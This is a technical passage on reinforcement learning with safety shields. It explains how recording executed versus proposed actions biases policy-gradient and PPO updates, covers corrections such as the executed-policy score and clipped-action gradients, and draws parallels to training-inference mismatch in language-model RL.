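Some theory also supports it. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, studied language models that learn from a fixed policy's data. They found that lowering the baseline by a constant adds an imitation term of exactly this form, weighted by that constant. The term discourages actions that the data cover poorly, which is known as pessimism. With it, they proved a performance guarantee relative to any policy that the data cover well, whereas their guarantee without it requires the data to cover every policy the learner might adopt. Unsafe actions are an extreme case of poor coverage because the shield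 never executes them. But the paper's analysis also relies on a penalty for straying from a reference policy, and it assumes fixed data, whereas with a shield the executed policy changes whenever the agent does.

With a shield, the imitation term is weighted by the critic's error, $V_K - v$. A critic's predictions usually start near zero, so the agent begins by imitating the shield if returns are positive and by learning to avoid the shield's actions if they are negative, as in the example with rewards of −1 and −2. Either effect fades as the critic improves. A designer who wants imitation could add it as a separate term and choose its weight directly.

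Even with a perfect critic, recording the executed action still shifts credit from the proposed action to the executed one. This makes the agent more likely to choose the shield's action only if that action does better than average. A failsafe controller that brakes hard will often do worse, because braking slows progress. The agent then learns not to choose braking itself, while the unsafe proposals that triggered the braking don't receive the penalty they should.

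### Why this is not gradient ascent

The biased update may still be acceptable when the baseline is exact and every logit has its own parameter. Its inner product with the correct gradient is then a sum of squared advantages with non-negative weights, so a small enough step cannot lower the shielded return.

Neural networks offer no such assurance, because each parameter affects several logits at once. Suppose that in case 1 an increase in some parameter raises A's logit by 1 unit, B's by 0.5 and C's by 2. The correct derivative of the shielded return is then

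$$1 \times 0.21 + 0.5 \times (-0.06) + 2 \times (-0.15) = -0.12,$$

because C gains more than A. The executed-action record with an exact baseline gives $0.21 - 0.105 = 0.105$. The learner would increase the parameter and the return would fall.

The update doesn't follow the unshielded return either. In case 2 with an exact baseline, it is (−0.21, 0.21, 0) whether C would earn −10 or +10 without the shield.

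The update need not be the gradient of any function, as Cao and colleagues also note for the off-policy updates they study. If it were a gradient, the effect of C's logit on A's update would equal the effect of A's logit on C's update. In case 1 with an exact baseline, raising C's logit changes A's update at a rate of −0.06, but C's update stays at zero whatever A's logit is. The learner is therefore not maximising a slightly different objective that we could inspect.

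The standard remedy for off-policy data is to weight each sample by its importance ratio. Han and Hu state that this works only if the data-gathering policy gives some probability to every action the learner's policy might choose. A shield violates this condition by design, since it never executes C, which the agent proposes half the time. Even if the condition held, weighting would estimate the return without the shield.

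The bias shrinks as overrides become rarer. According to *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), some biased estimates still have theoretical guarantees of improvement if the two policies are close enough. For a softmax policy, no logit's score can exceed 1 in absolute value, so an override on one step in a hundred has only a modest effect.

### Gaussian policies

Continuous actions usually come from a Gaussian policy, whose scores have no such limit. If the mean is $\mu$, the standard deviation is $\sigma$ and the recorded action is $x$, the scores for the two parameters are

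$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta}{\partial \mu} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta}{\partial \log \sigma} = \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} - 1.$$

The score for the mean grows with the distance between the action and the mean, and the score for $\log\sigma$ grows with the square of that distance. When the agent samples the action itself, both scores average to zero and the distance is rarely more than two or three standard deviations, but a shield's replacement action can be any distance from the mean.

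A car's policy might draw its acceleration from a Gaussian with a mean of 1 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². If the gap to the car ahead becomes too small, the shield brakes at 8 m/s². The executed action is then 9 m/s² below the mean, or 18 standard deviations.

In a batch of 100 steps with one such override, where every advantage has size 1 and a random sign, the other 99 steps largely cancel out. Their contributions to the mean's update typically add up to about 10 in units of $1/\sigma$, while the override contributes 18. For $\log\sigma$, the figures are about 14 and 323. So a shield that intervenes on 1 per cent of steps can determine the direction of the whole update.

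If the override has a positive advantage, the update pulls the mean towards hard braking and makes the policy much wider. A negative advantage reverses both effects. If the learner had stored the proposed action instead, the score for this step would have been of ordinary size, because that action was sampled from the Gaussian.

A wider policy may also lead to more overrides. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), a study of legged robots on skateboards, describes a similar feedback loop for Gaussian policies whose actions are clipped to a fixed range. As the variance grows, the policy samples more out-of-range actions, and their squared distances from the mean enter the gradient.

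Projection is often milder because, when the mean lies inside the safe set, the nearest safe action is closer to the mean than the proposal was and so has a smaller score. The average score is still not zero. Suppose the safe range extends one standard deviation either side of the mean. The shield then clips 32 per cent of proposals, and the average score for $\log\sigma$ is about −0.48. With positive returns and no baseline, this steadily narrows the policy and reduces exploration, because clipped actions vary less than the proposals. *Marginal Policy Gradients* lists updating on the clipped action as one of two common practices and classifies it as off-policy.

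Projection also produces large scores if the policy's mean is unsafe. If a car's steering policy has a mean of 14 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the shield limits steering to 10 degrees, the executed action is almost always 10 degrees, which is eight standard deviations below the mean. The advantage of that action over an exact baseline is close to zero on average, but individual returns still vary by chance, and the learner multiplies that noise by a score about eight times the usual size.

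In experiments, recording the executed action hurt training with replacement but helped with projection, on average over five algorithms. This may be because, as Krasowski and colleagues suggest, replacement changes the action more than projection does, which makes the executed action less likely under the agent's policy.

### Recording both actions

In the record called "both", the entries for proposals, together with the steps where the shield changed nothing, give the correct gradient. (A penalty on the proposal changes the objective, but these entries still give the correct gradient of the penalised return.) The extra entries then add the term

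$$\sum_{a \neq b} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, K(b \mid s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b \mid s)\, \big[Q_K(s,b) - v(s)\big],$$

which has no place in the policy gradient.

In case 2, without a penalty or a baseline, the correct part is (−0.21, 0.06, 0.15) and the extra part is (−0.15, 0.40, −0.25). Their sum is (−0.36, 0.46, −0.10), so C's logit falls when it should rise. With an exact baseline, the sum is (−0.255, 0.18, 0.075), which has the right signs but only half the correct increase for C. The correct entries reduce the bias but don't cancel it. For a Gaussian policy, the extra entries also add the very large scores.

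### Why action-value learners can use the executed action

Q-learning and similar methods learn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that often come from older policies. For a stored step, Q-learning moves its estimate of $Q(s,b)$ towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. This target depends on what happens after $b$, so it holds no matter who chose $b$, and the update uses no score or log-probability.

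Langlois and Everitt proved that tabular Q-learning trained on executed actions converges to the optimal values of the problem without overrides, provided that every action keeps being executed in every state. A shield blocks unsafe actions, so the value estimates for those actions may stay arbitrarily wrong. The learner should therefore look for the best next action only among the safe ones, as Gros and colleagues recommend. They also restrict the agent to safe actions when it chooses how to act, because if the highest-valued action is unsafe, the safe action nearest to it may not be the best safe action.

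## Can the true probability of the executed action be used?

The true probability can be used if the learner can calculate it. The executed-action record uses 0.2 as the probability of B, but B's true probability is 0.7. If the learner differentiates the logarithm of the true probability instead, the gradient estimate is correct again and often less noisy than the estimate built on proposals. Calculating the true probability is difficult because the learner has to know which other proposals would also have led to B.

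### The score of the executed policy

The executed policy $\pi_K(b \mid s)$ adds up the probabilities of all the proposals that lead to $b$. If the replacement rule does not depend on $\theta$, differentiating its logarithm gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_K(b \mid s) = \sum_a w(a \mid s,b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad w(a \mid s,b) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, K(b \mid s,a)}{\pi_K(b \mid s)}.$$

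By Bayes' rule, the weight $w$ is the probability that the agent proposed $a$, given that the shield executed $b$. The score of the executed policy is therefore the average score of the proposals that could have produced $b$, weighted by $w$.

In the three-action example, two in seven executions of B come from a proposal of B and five in seven from a proposal of C. The score of B under the executed policy is

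$$\tfrac{2}{7} \times (-0.3, 0.8, -0.5) + \tfrac{5}{7} \times (-0.3, -0.2, 0.5) \approx (-0.3,\ 0.086,\ 0.214).$$

In case 2, where only B earns a reward, the expected update is 0.7 times this score, or (−0.21, 0.06, 0.15), which is the correct gradient. The update is also correct in case 1, where only A earns a reward, because A has only one possible source and its score is therefore unchanged. The scores also average to zero under the executed policy, so a baseline no longer changes the expected update.

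If the agent in case 2 proposes B and the shield lets it through, the update raises the logit of C by 0.214 and that of B by only 0.086, even though the agent made the safe choice. Such updates look odd individually but are correct on average, because both proposals lead to the same reward and an executed B is more likely to have come from a proposal of C. As a result, this score does not train the agent to prefer B to C.

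If the replacement rule does depend on $\theta$, differentiating the full executed probability takes care of that too. For the shield that executes the first safe action in the agent's ranking, this gives the true gradient without a separate score for the second draw. (That shield's executed policy is the renormalised policy that masking uses, and probabilistic logic shields differentiate a similar one inside PPO, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes.)

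### Why the estimate is less noisy

Consider a single step with return $G$, and suppose that the proposal affects $G$ only through the executed action. The two estimates are

$$g_1 = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, G, \qquad g_2 = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_K(b \mid s)\, G.$$

Now hold $s$, $b$ and $G$ fixed and average $g_1$ over the proposals that could have led to $b$. The return stays the same and the score averages to that of the executed policy, so

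$$\mathbb{E}[g_1 \mid s, b, G] = g_2.$$

Averaging both sides shows that the two estimates have the same mean. The law of total variance then gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(g_1) = \mathrm{Var}(g_2) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(g_1 \mid s, b, G)\big],$$

and the last term cannot be negative. Statisticians call this kind of averaging Rao-Blackwellisation.

The proof extends to whole episodes if we hold the full sequence of states, executed actions and rewards fixed. It also covers random replacement, since it does not require the shield to be deterministic.

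In case 2 without a baseline, $g_2$ reduces the variance of a one-sample estimate, summed over the three logits, from 0.316 to 0.030. With the exact baseline of 0.7, it reduces the variance from 0.079 to 0.053. The second reduction is smaller because the noise that $g_2$ removes is proportional to the squared advantage of the executed action, which the baseline has already made smaller.

Using the executed action's true probability gains nothing if only one proposal could have led to that action. For example, some continuous-control programs squeeze a Gaussian sample into the allowed range with the smooth function tanh, which maps different proposals to different actions. The executed action's density then differs from the proposal's only by a factor that does not depend on $\theta$. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* that this factor cancels in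 PPO's importance ratio. It also drops out of the score, because its logarithm has zero gradient with respect to $\theta$.

### When the proposal matters in its own right

The proof fails if the return depends on the proposal other than through the executed action, most commonly because of a penalty for overrides. Suppose the designer in case 2 subtracts 1 whenever the agent proposes C, so that C earns 0 and B still earns 1. The correct gradient is (−0.06, 0.16, −0.10). The executed policy's score averages over proposals B and C, so it is the same for both. Multiplying the penalised reward by this score gives (−0.06, 0.017, 0.043) instead, which raises the logit of C, the action the penalty was meant to discourage.

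Fujita and Maeda give a remedy for clipped actions that also applies to shields. The learner uses the proposal's score for the immediate reward, which includes the penalty, and the executed policy's score for the discounted return that follows.

A shield's memory can cause the same problem. If the shield counts overrides and takes over permanently after the third, proposing C lowers the expected later return compared with proposing B. A memory that depends only on states and executed actions does not cause this problem, provided the learner uses the replacement rule that applied at that step.

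### Clipped Gaussian actions

The best-studied application is the simplest projection, which clips a number to a range. Let the range run from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, and let $F_\theta$ be the cumulative distribution function of the agent's policy, meaning the probability that a proposal falls at or below a given value. Fujita and Maeda's clipped action policy gradient replaces the usual log-probability with

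$$\begin{cases} \log F_\theta(\alpha \mid s) & \text{if the proposal is at or below } \alpha, \\ \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) & \text{if it lies inside the range}, \\ \log\big(1 - F_\theta(\beta \mid s)\big) & \text{if it is at or above } \beta. \end{cases}$$

The first line is the probability that the environment receives exactly $\alpha$, and the last line is the probability that it receives exactly $\beta$. If an action has several components that are independent given the state, as in most Gaussian policies, each component gets one such term.

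Suppose the upper limit lies one standard deviation above the policy's mean. The table compares the scores for two proposals beyond the limit with the scores for the clipped action, calculated in two ways.

| What the learner scores | Score for $\mu$, in units of $1/\sigma$ | Score for $\log\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1.5 standard deviations above the mean | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Proposal 2.5 standard deviations above the mean | 2.5 | 5.25 |
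| Clipped action, under the agent's own Gaussian | 1 | 0 |
| Clipped action, under the executed policy | 1.53 | 1.53 |

The last row is the average score of the proposals beyond the limit. Recording the proposal gives the same average but with high variance, while using the clipped action's score under the original Gaussian gives the wrong average.

Using the executed policy also avoids the extreme scores that a distant replacement can cause. In the earlier example of the braking car, the replacement had a score of −18/σ for the mean under the agent's Gaussian. If the shield brakes whenever the proposal exceeds a fixed limit two standard deviations above the current mean, braking has a probability of 2.3 per cent under the executed policy and a score of about +2.4/σ. The score is positive because raising the mean makes braking more likely.

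When nearly every proposal falls outside the range, the score is almost zero. The car with a mean steering angle of 14 degrees and a limit of 10 still steers by 10 degrees if the learner changes the mean slightly. The correct gradient in that state is practically zero. The clipped estimator matches it on every sample, while the estimator based on the proposal's score matches it only on average. The clipped estimator's lower noise does not help the agent get out of such a state.

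Fujita and Maeda first tested the estimator on one-step problems where the best action was zero in every dimension. Learning was faster with it than with the usual estimator in problems of up to 100 dimensions. The two learning curves were hard to tell apart when each batch had 100 samples instead of five. The estimator also reduced variance less when the policy was so narrow that few samples fell outside the range.

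They then trained PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), on ten simulated robotics tasks, with 50 runs per setting. After a million steps, their results table shows that the new estimator gave a significantly higher average return over training (p < 0.025) on seven tasks for PPO and four for TRPO, but the paper's text gives three and seven. The largest gains came on the harder tasks. Over ten million steps on a simulated humanoid, the new estimator raised PPO's average return from 3,107 to 3,650 and TRPO's from 2,743 to 3,353. On a task where the humanoid has to stand up, PPO did slightly but not significantly worse with the new estimator.

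Fujita and Maeda suggest that PPO is more sensitive to noise than TRPO because it updates on 64 actions at a time, while TRPO updates on 5,000. In these tasks the clipping only enforced motor limits, so the results are evidence about noise in projection and don't show how well the method would work with a failsafe controller.

### Other transformations

*Marginal Policy Gradients* generalises the result to any fixed function that transforms the action before it reaches the environment. Its main theorem gives the exact reduction in variance and does not require the components of an action to be independent.

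The paper's new case is an action that specifies a direction, such as the direction in which a game character moves or attacks. The agent samples a vector from a Gaussian, and the program keeps only its direction, so all vectors along one ray have the same effect. The probability density of a direction has no simple formula, but a recursion computes the terms needed for the gradient in time proportional to the number of dimensions.

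On a navigation task where the agent had to cross a platform without falling off, the new estimator had about half the variance of the standard one, both at the start of training and after convergence. It was the only one of the three methods tested to reach the maximum return. In one-on-one matches of the video game *King of Glory*, it also beat the built-in opponent more often than the standard estimator did.

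### What the learner has to know

For discrete actions, using the formula requires knowing what the shield would do with actions the agent did not propose. To find that B has probability 0.7, the learner must know that the shield would have replaced C with B, even on a step where the agent proposed B. One check per step is then no longer enough for a replacement shield.

The learner can sometimes avoid the extra checks. If the shield never uses A as a replacement, an executed A must have been proposed, and its score needs no correction. If the shield has a single fixed backup action, the learner needs the shield's verdicts on the other actions only on steps where the backup is executed. If the shield draws its replacement at random, the learner can't skip the checks, because any safe action may be a replacement. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026)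 gives the executed policy for this case by dividing the total probability of the unsafe actions equally among the safe ones. In the example, A would have probability 0.55 and B 0.45.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a shield as a function that takes the history and the agent's action distribution and returns the distribution to execute. Such a shield provides the executed policy directly. But the shields constructed in the paper renormalise over the safe actions, so they too need the whole safe set.

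If checking an action takes little compute but listing all actions is impractical, the learner can approximate the average by sampling. When the shield always gives the same replacement for the same proposal, the learner can draw extra proposals from the policy, run each one through the shield, and average the scores of the original proposal and any extra ones that lead to the same executed action. The estimate stays unbiased because, given the executed action, the extra proposals have the same distribution as the original. This requires more calls to the shield but no more steps in the environment. It works only where a whole set of proposals leads to exactly the same action, as with a failsafe controller.

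Projection is harder to handle in several dimensions because probability concentrates on the boundary of the safe set. According to Markgraf and colleagues, when the safe set is convex, the unsafe proposals that project to a given boundary point are those that lie outward from it, perpendicular to the boundary. The learner has to integrate the Gaussian's density over all of them.

The true probability of the executed action is easy to compute for a single flat limit, and for a box with independent components, where the probability of landing in a corner is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. When limits don't meet at right angles, a wedge of proposals projects to the corner, and the probability of that wedge generally has no simple formula. On a curved boundary, the calculation also involves the curvature, which a shield may not compute if it finds the nearest safe action by numerical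 optimisation.

Markgraf and colleagues conclude that the projected policy has no closed form in general, and they use the proposal's score instead, as Gros and colleagues recommend. They also consider an earlier suggestion to project the policy's mean first and then sample around it. The difficulty remains because the sample may still be unsafe and need a second projection.

The pile-up at the limits can be large in practice. He et al. trained a simulated walker with 80 muscles, using PPO with clipped Gaussian actions. About 89 per cent of executed muscle commands were within 5 per cent of a limit, and 82 per cent of the policy's means lay outside the allowed range. When a Gaussian's mean is outside the range, at least half of its samples are too, so a clipped estimator would have had a lot of noise to remove.

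Even so, few programs seem to use such a correction. He and colleagues cite both estimators as known corrections, but Stable-Baselines3, the popular library they used, clips only the copy of the action it sends to the environment and stores the original sample. *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023) calls Fujita and Maeda's correction a "less-frequently used modification" of PPO that may help in some environments.

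Another approach is to change the policy's distribution. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* uses a beta distribution, which only produces actions within the allowed range. According to *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021), a policy with this distribution must become almost deterministic before it chooses actions near a limit with high probability. A clipped Gaussian can do so while keeping a wide spread. A beta distribution also suits only limits that are known in advance, whereas the safe range under a shield usually changes from state to state.

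## What happens to PPO's importance ratio and clipping?

PPO's importance ratio stays correct under a shield if the program records the action the agent proposed. If the program instead records the executed action and computes its probability under the agent's own policy, the ratio is wrong. Whether the error is visible in the ratio depends on which log-probability the program stored with the action.

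The table gives the ratio for a step in the three-action example where the agent proposes C and the shield executes B, before the learner has made any update.

| Numerator | Denominator | Ratio | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| C under the agent's policy | C under the agent's policy | 0.5/0.5 = 1 | correct |
| B under the agent's policy | C under the agent's policy | 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 | biased, and clipping acts at once |
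| B under the agent's policy | B under the agent's policy | 0.2/0.2 = 1 | biased, with no visible sign |
| B under the agent's policy | B under the executed policy | 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29 | aims at the unshielded return but misses C |
| B under the executed policy | B under the executed policy | 0.7/0.7 = 1 | correct |

Markgraf and colleagues restrict their theorems to algorithms that follow directly from the policy gradient theorem, and exclude PPO as out of scope. The shield results below are therefore derived from PPO's definition and are not published theorems. The language model results come from published work.

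### The proposed action in both places

With the proposal on record, the replacement rule cancels:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,K(b \mid s,a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,K(b \mid s,a)} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

PPO therefore needs no knowledge of the shield, and overridden steps keep the correct weight on later passes over the batch.

Clipping acts on changes in what the agent proposes, whereas a designer usually cares about changes in what the system does. A limit on the first also limits the second. The executed policy's ratio is a weighted average of the proposals' ratios,

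$$\frac{\pi_{K,\theta}(b \mid s)}{\pi_{K,\text{old}}(b \mid s)} = \sum_a w_{\text{old}}(a \mid s,b)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)},$$

where $w_{\text{old}}$ is the probability, under the data-gathering policy, that an executed $b$ came from a proposal of $a$. If every proposal's ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so does every executed action's.

The same holds for the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

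$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{K,\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_{K,\theta}) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which states that passing two distributions through the same rule cannot make them easier to tell apart. Here, the divergence between the old and new distributions of the pair $(a,b)$ equals the divergence between the proposals, because $K$ is the same in both. Discarding $a$ from the pair cannot increase the divergence.

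The argument fails if the replacement rule depends on the policy, because $K$ then changes during the update.

PPO's limit on policy changes may also be tighter than necessary. Suppose an update moves 0.2 of probability from C to B, so that the policy's probabilities for A, B and C become 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. B's ratio is then 2, and the KL divergence between the old and new proposals is 0.117. Because the shield replaces C with B, the executed policy is still 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. PPO would therefore limit a change that has no effect on behaviour. If the learner can calculate the executed policy's probabilities, using them in both the numerator and denominator of the ratio avoids this problem.

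### The executed action beside the proposal's log-probability

A program can easily produce a mismatched record by overwriting the action in its buffer but keeping the log-probability computed at sampling time. The ratio in the example is then 0.4 before any learning, well below the lower clipping limit of 0.8.

With an advantage of −1, the unclipped term is −0.4 and the clipped term is −0.8. PPO takes the smaller, −0.8, which is constant, so the step contributes no gradient. With an advantage of +1, the terms are 0.4 and 0.8. PPO takes 0.4, which changes with the policy, so the step does contribute a gradient. Overridden steps can therefore make the agent more likely to propose B, but never less likely.

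The upper clipping limit also takes effect too late. A step with a positive advantage normally stops contributing to the gradient once B's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.24, but here the ratio doesn't reach 1.2 until that probability is 0.6.

With an exact baseline, the first expected update in case 1 is (0.165, −0.09, −0.075) instead of (0.21, −0.06, −0.15), so C's logit falls at half the correct rate. In case 2 it is (−0.183, 0.138, 0.045) instead of (−0.21, 0.06, 0.15).

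The effect reverses if the replacement is more probable than the proposal, as often happens with projection. Suppose a Gaussian policy proposes an action 2.5 standard deviations above its mean and the shield clips it to 1 standard deviation above. The ratio is then about 13.8. If the advantage is positive, PPO's clipping removes the gradient. PPO sets no upper limit on the ratio for negative advantages, so the gradient is then 13.8 times its usual size. Some implementations add a limit, and *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) uses a version that ignores such samples once the ratio passes 3.

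A replacement far from the policy's mean can bring the ratio close to zero. In the earlier example of the braking car, the executed action lies 18 standard deviations below the mean. If the proposed action was two standard deviations above the mean, the ratio is $e^{-160}$, and the step contributes almost nothing, whatever its advantage. PPO then learns only from steps without overrides.

### The executed action in both places

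If the program recomputes the old log-probability for the executed action, the ratio starts at 1, as it normally does. The first update still has the bias that comes from recording the executed action. In case 1 with an exact baseline, for example, the update is (0.21, −0.21, 0).

On later passes the ratio tracks how often the agent would propose B, not how often the shield would execute it. Moving 0.2 of probability from C to B doubles the ratio on 70 per cent of steps, although behaviour stays the same. The opposite error is worse for safety margins that rely on small policy changes. Suppose there is a second unsafe action, D, which the shield replaces with A. Probability can then move from C to D without changing the ratio of any recorded action, while executed behaviour shifts from B to A. A limit on these ratios therefore does not limit behaviour. (Masking has its own version of this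 error: *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026) warns that a ratio computed without the mask evaluates a different policy from the one that gathered the data.)

Liu (2026), in *The Issue of Data Drifting in PPO*, analysed a related algorithm that penalises the ratio instead of clipping it. When the data come from one policy and the denominator from another, the solution typically favours actions that are more common in the data than under the denominator's policy. In the example, this means B. Liu's proof assumes that every action has a positive probability in the data. C has none, so the objective contains no term for it, and its probability is whatever remains after those of A and B are set.

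### Dividing by the probability of execution

The textbook correction for off-policy data divides by the probability with which the data-gathering policy took the action. For a shield that is the executed policy, which gives a weight of 0.3/0.3 = 1 for A and 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29 for B. The weighted average reward is then

$$0.3 \times 1 \times r_A + 0.7 \times \tfrac{0.2}{0.7} \times r_B = 0.3\,r_A + 0.2\,r_B.$$

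The return without the shield would also include $0.5\,r_C$, which is missing from the estimate because the shield never executes C. In case 2, the estimate is 0.2 whether C would earn −10 or +10, while the true unshielded returns are −4.8 and 5.2, respectively.

The weights average 0.5 instead of 1, and the shortfall equals C's probability. In an episode with ten such steps, the product of the weights averages about 0.001. In effect, the method estimates the return of an agent whose episode ends at its first unsafe proposal, with no further reward. Rescaling the weights to average 1 does not recover C either. In the one-step example, it gives 0.4 for case 2, which is the return under masking.

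A starting ratio of 0.29 would cause the same one-sided clipping in PPO as 0.4 does. An off-policy weight therefore works better as a separate factor outside the clipped ratio.

### Early stopping, entropy and advantages

Many PPO programs stop reusing a batch once the policy has moved too far. OpenAI's *Source code for spinup.algos.pytorch.ppo.ppo* allows up to 80 policy steps per batch by default and sets a target KL divergence of 0.01. A common estimate of the divergence is the average of the old log-probability minus the new one.

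If the record holds the proposal, this estimates the change in proposals, which bounds the change in behaviour. If the record instead holds B with C's log-probability, the estimate is 0.46 before the first update. A program that checks the estimate before each step would then stop without ever training the policy.

If both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio use B, the KL estimate can be negative. When the policy shifts 0.2 of probability from C to B, the estimate is −0.49, so early stopping would not trigger, although the true divergence between the old and new proposal distributions is 0.117. A common alternative averages $\rho - 1 - \log \rho$, which is never negative. It gives 0.215, which is also wrong because the samples do not come from the policy in the denominator.

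An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its probability across actions. If the program computes the bonus from the agent's own distribution, it can reward variety that the shield removes, whichever action the program records. In the example, the proposed actions have an entropy of 1.03 nats and the executed actions 0.61. An agent that splits its proposals evenly between B and C has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but the environment always receives B because the shield replaces C with B. Once C has become rare, the bonus raises its probability again without making behaviour more varied. The executed policy's entropy would measure exploration properly, but computing it requires the same knowledge of the shield as computing the executed policy's score.

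Generalised advantage estimation uses rewards and the critic's state values, which don't depend on which action the buffer stores. Unless the record adds a penalty, each step therefore has the same advantage under either choice, and errors arise only in the score and the ratio. Markgraf and colleagues proved, for the simpler algorithm A2C, that treating a projection as part of the environment or as part of the policy gives identical updates if the learner uses these advantages and computes the score for the proposed action. Their argument extends to PPO because PPO's ratio only adds a second log-probability of the same action.

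PPO implementations also tend to normalize advantages to average zero over a batch. In a problem with one state, this acts as an exact baseline and removes the part of the bias that pushes the policy to imitate the shield. With many states, the advantages average zero over the batch but not within each state, so some of this bias remains.

### What current libraries store

If a shield is placed in an environment wrapper, the buffer usually records the correct action and log-probability without further effort. The standard action wrapper in Gymnasium, a widely used environment interface, applies a function to the action just before the environment's step. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm* stores the sampled action with its log-probability, so the wrapper normally changes neither stored value.

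For discrete action spaces, the program sends the environment the same array that it later stores, whereas for continuous ones it makes a separate, clipped copy. If a wrapper that handles several environments at once overwrites unsafe entries in the shared array, it changes the stored actions but not their log-probabilities, which could produce a ratio of 0.4. Writing the replacements to a new array avoids this.

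TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, applies action transforms just before the environment receives the action. According to the documentation for one such transform, the original entry stays unchanged, so TorchRL keeps the action the policy proposed. However, the transform is also documented to convert the action by default when a replay buffer calls it. A user who attaches it to both the environment and the buffer could therefore end up with a converted action and the log-probability of the original action.

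These defaults do not help when the shield runs inside the policy's own sampling function, because the library then treats the shield's output as the agent's action.

### Checks before and during training

The simplest check is to compute every ratio before the first update. According to a comment in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*, the ratio "should be one at the first iteration". It helps to look at overridden steps separately, because the batch average can hide them when overrides are rare. Ratios that differ from 1 on the other steps point to another cause, such as dropout.

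This check cannot detect when the executed action is used in both places, but three others can. The table shows the average result each should give over many samples in the example.

| Check | Proposal | B with C's log-probability | B in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio on overridden steps before the first update | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Average first update if every advantage is +1 | (0, 0, 0) | (0.09, 0.26, −0.35) | (0, 0.5, −0.5) |
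| Average of minus the log-probability of the stored action, recomputed (entropy is 1.03) | 1.03 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Average ratio after 0.2 of probability moves from C to B | 1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The second check requires switching off advantage rescaling, because rescaling would turn constant advantages into zeros. For a Gaussian policy, an equivalent of the third check is to subtract the policy's mean from each stored action and divide by the standard deviation. The results should have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If 1 per cent of the stored actions are braking actions 18 standard deviations from the mean, the variance exceeds 4.

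### The same fault in language-model training

Language models are often trained on mismatched data even without a shield. A fast inference engine samples the text, and a separate training program computes the gradients. Each token, a word or part of one, is an action, and the text before it is the state. Even with identical weights, the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token because their rounding and low-level code differ. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the difference is small on average but can reach 1.0, the largest possible value, for extreme tokens.

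*Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), the documentation of an open-source training library, lists a common mistake that corresponds to having B in both places. The program uses the trainer to compute both the numerator and the denominator of PPO's ratio, and ignores the engine that sampled the text. The ratio starts at 1, even though the data come from a different distribution than the trainer's.

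The library offers two remedies for PPO. One uses the sampler's own probability as the denominator. The other keeps the trainer's old probability there and multiplies the whole clipped objective by a separate weight,

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{sampler}}(a \mid s)}.$$

The clipped ratio then measures only the policy's movement during the update. Rare tokens can have enormous weights, so *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* (Yao et al., 2025) proposed capping the weights, a method called truncated importance sampling. Masked importance sampling instead discards tokens or whole responses with extreme weights.

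*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a weight for each token corrects the choice of the next token but not the probability of the text before it. Multiplying the weights over a whole response corrects both, but the product grows quickly. In Li's example, an average ratio of 1.1 gives a product of about 2.6 after 10 tokens and almost 13,800 after 100, so a fixed cut-off would discard long answers.

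Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, traced the instability to an imitation term they call drift, which also appears when a shielded agent records executed actions. Subtracting the average reward of a group of answers does not remove drift, because the expected reward still differs from zero at individual token positions. They therefore apply score centring at each position. This is practical because a language model provides the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and storing only the top 128 worked as well as storing them all.

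The main test trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems while reducing the precision of the sampler's arithmetic. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, even uncorrected training was stable. At the lowest precision, score centring reached 30 per cent training accuracy and truncated importance sampling 12 per cent, while every other method ended below 5 per cent. In tests on a smaller model, where the sampler instead used model weights up to 64 updates old, combining score centring with importance weights worked best. PPO training collapsed when the sampler's arithmetic was imprecise, but not when its weights were old.

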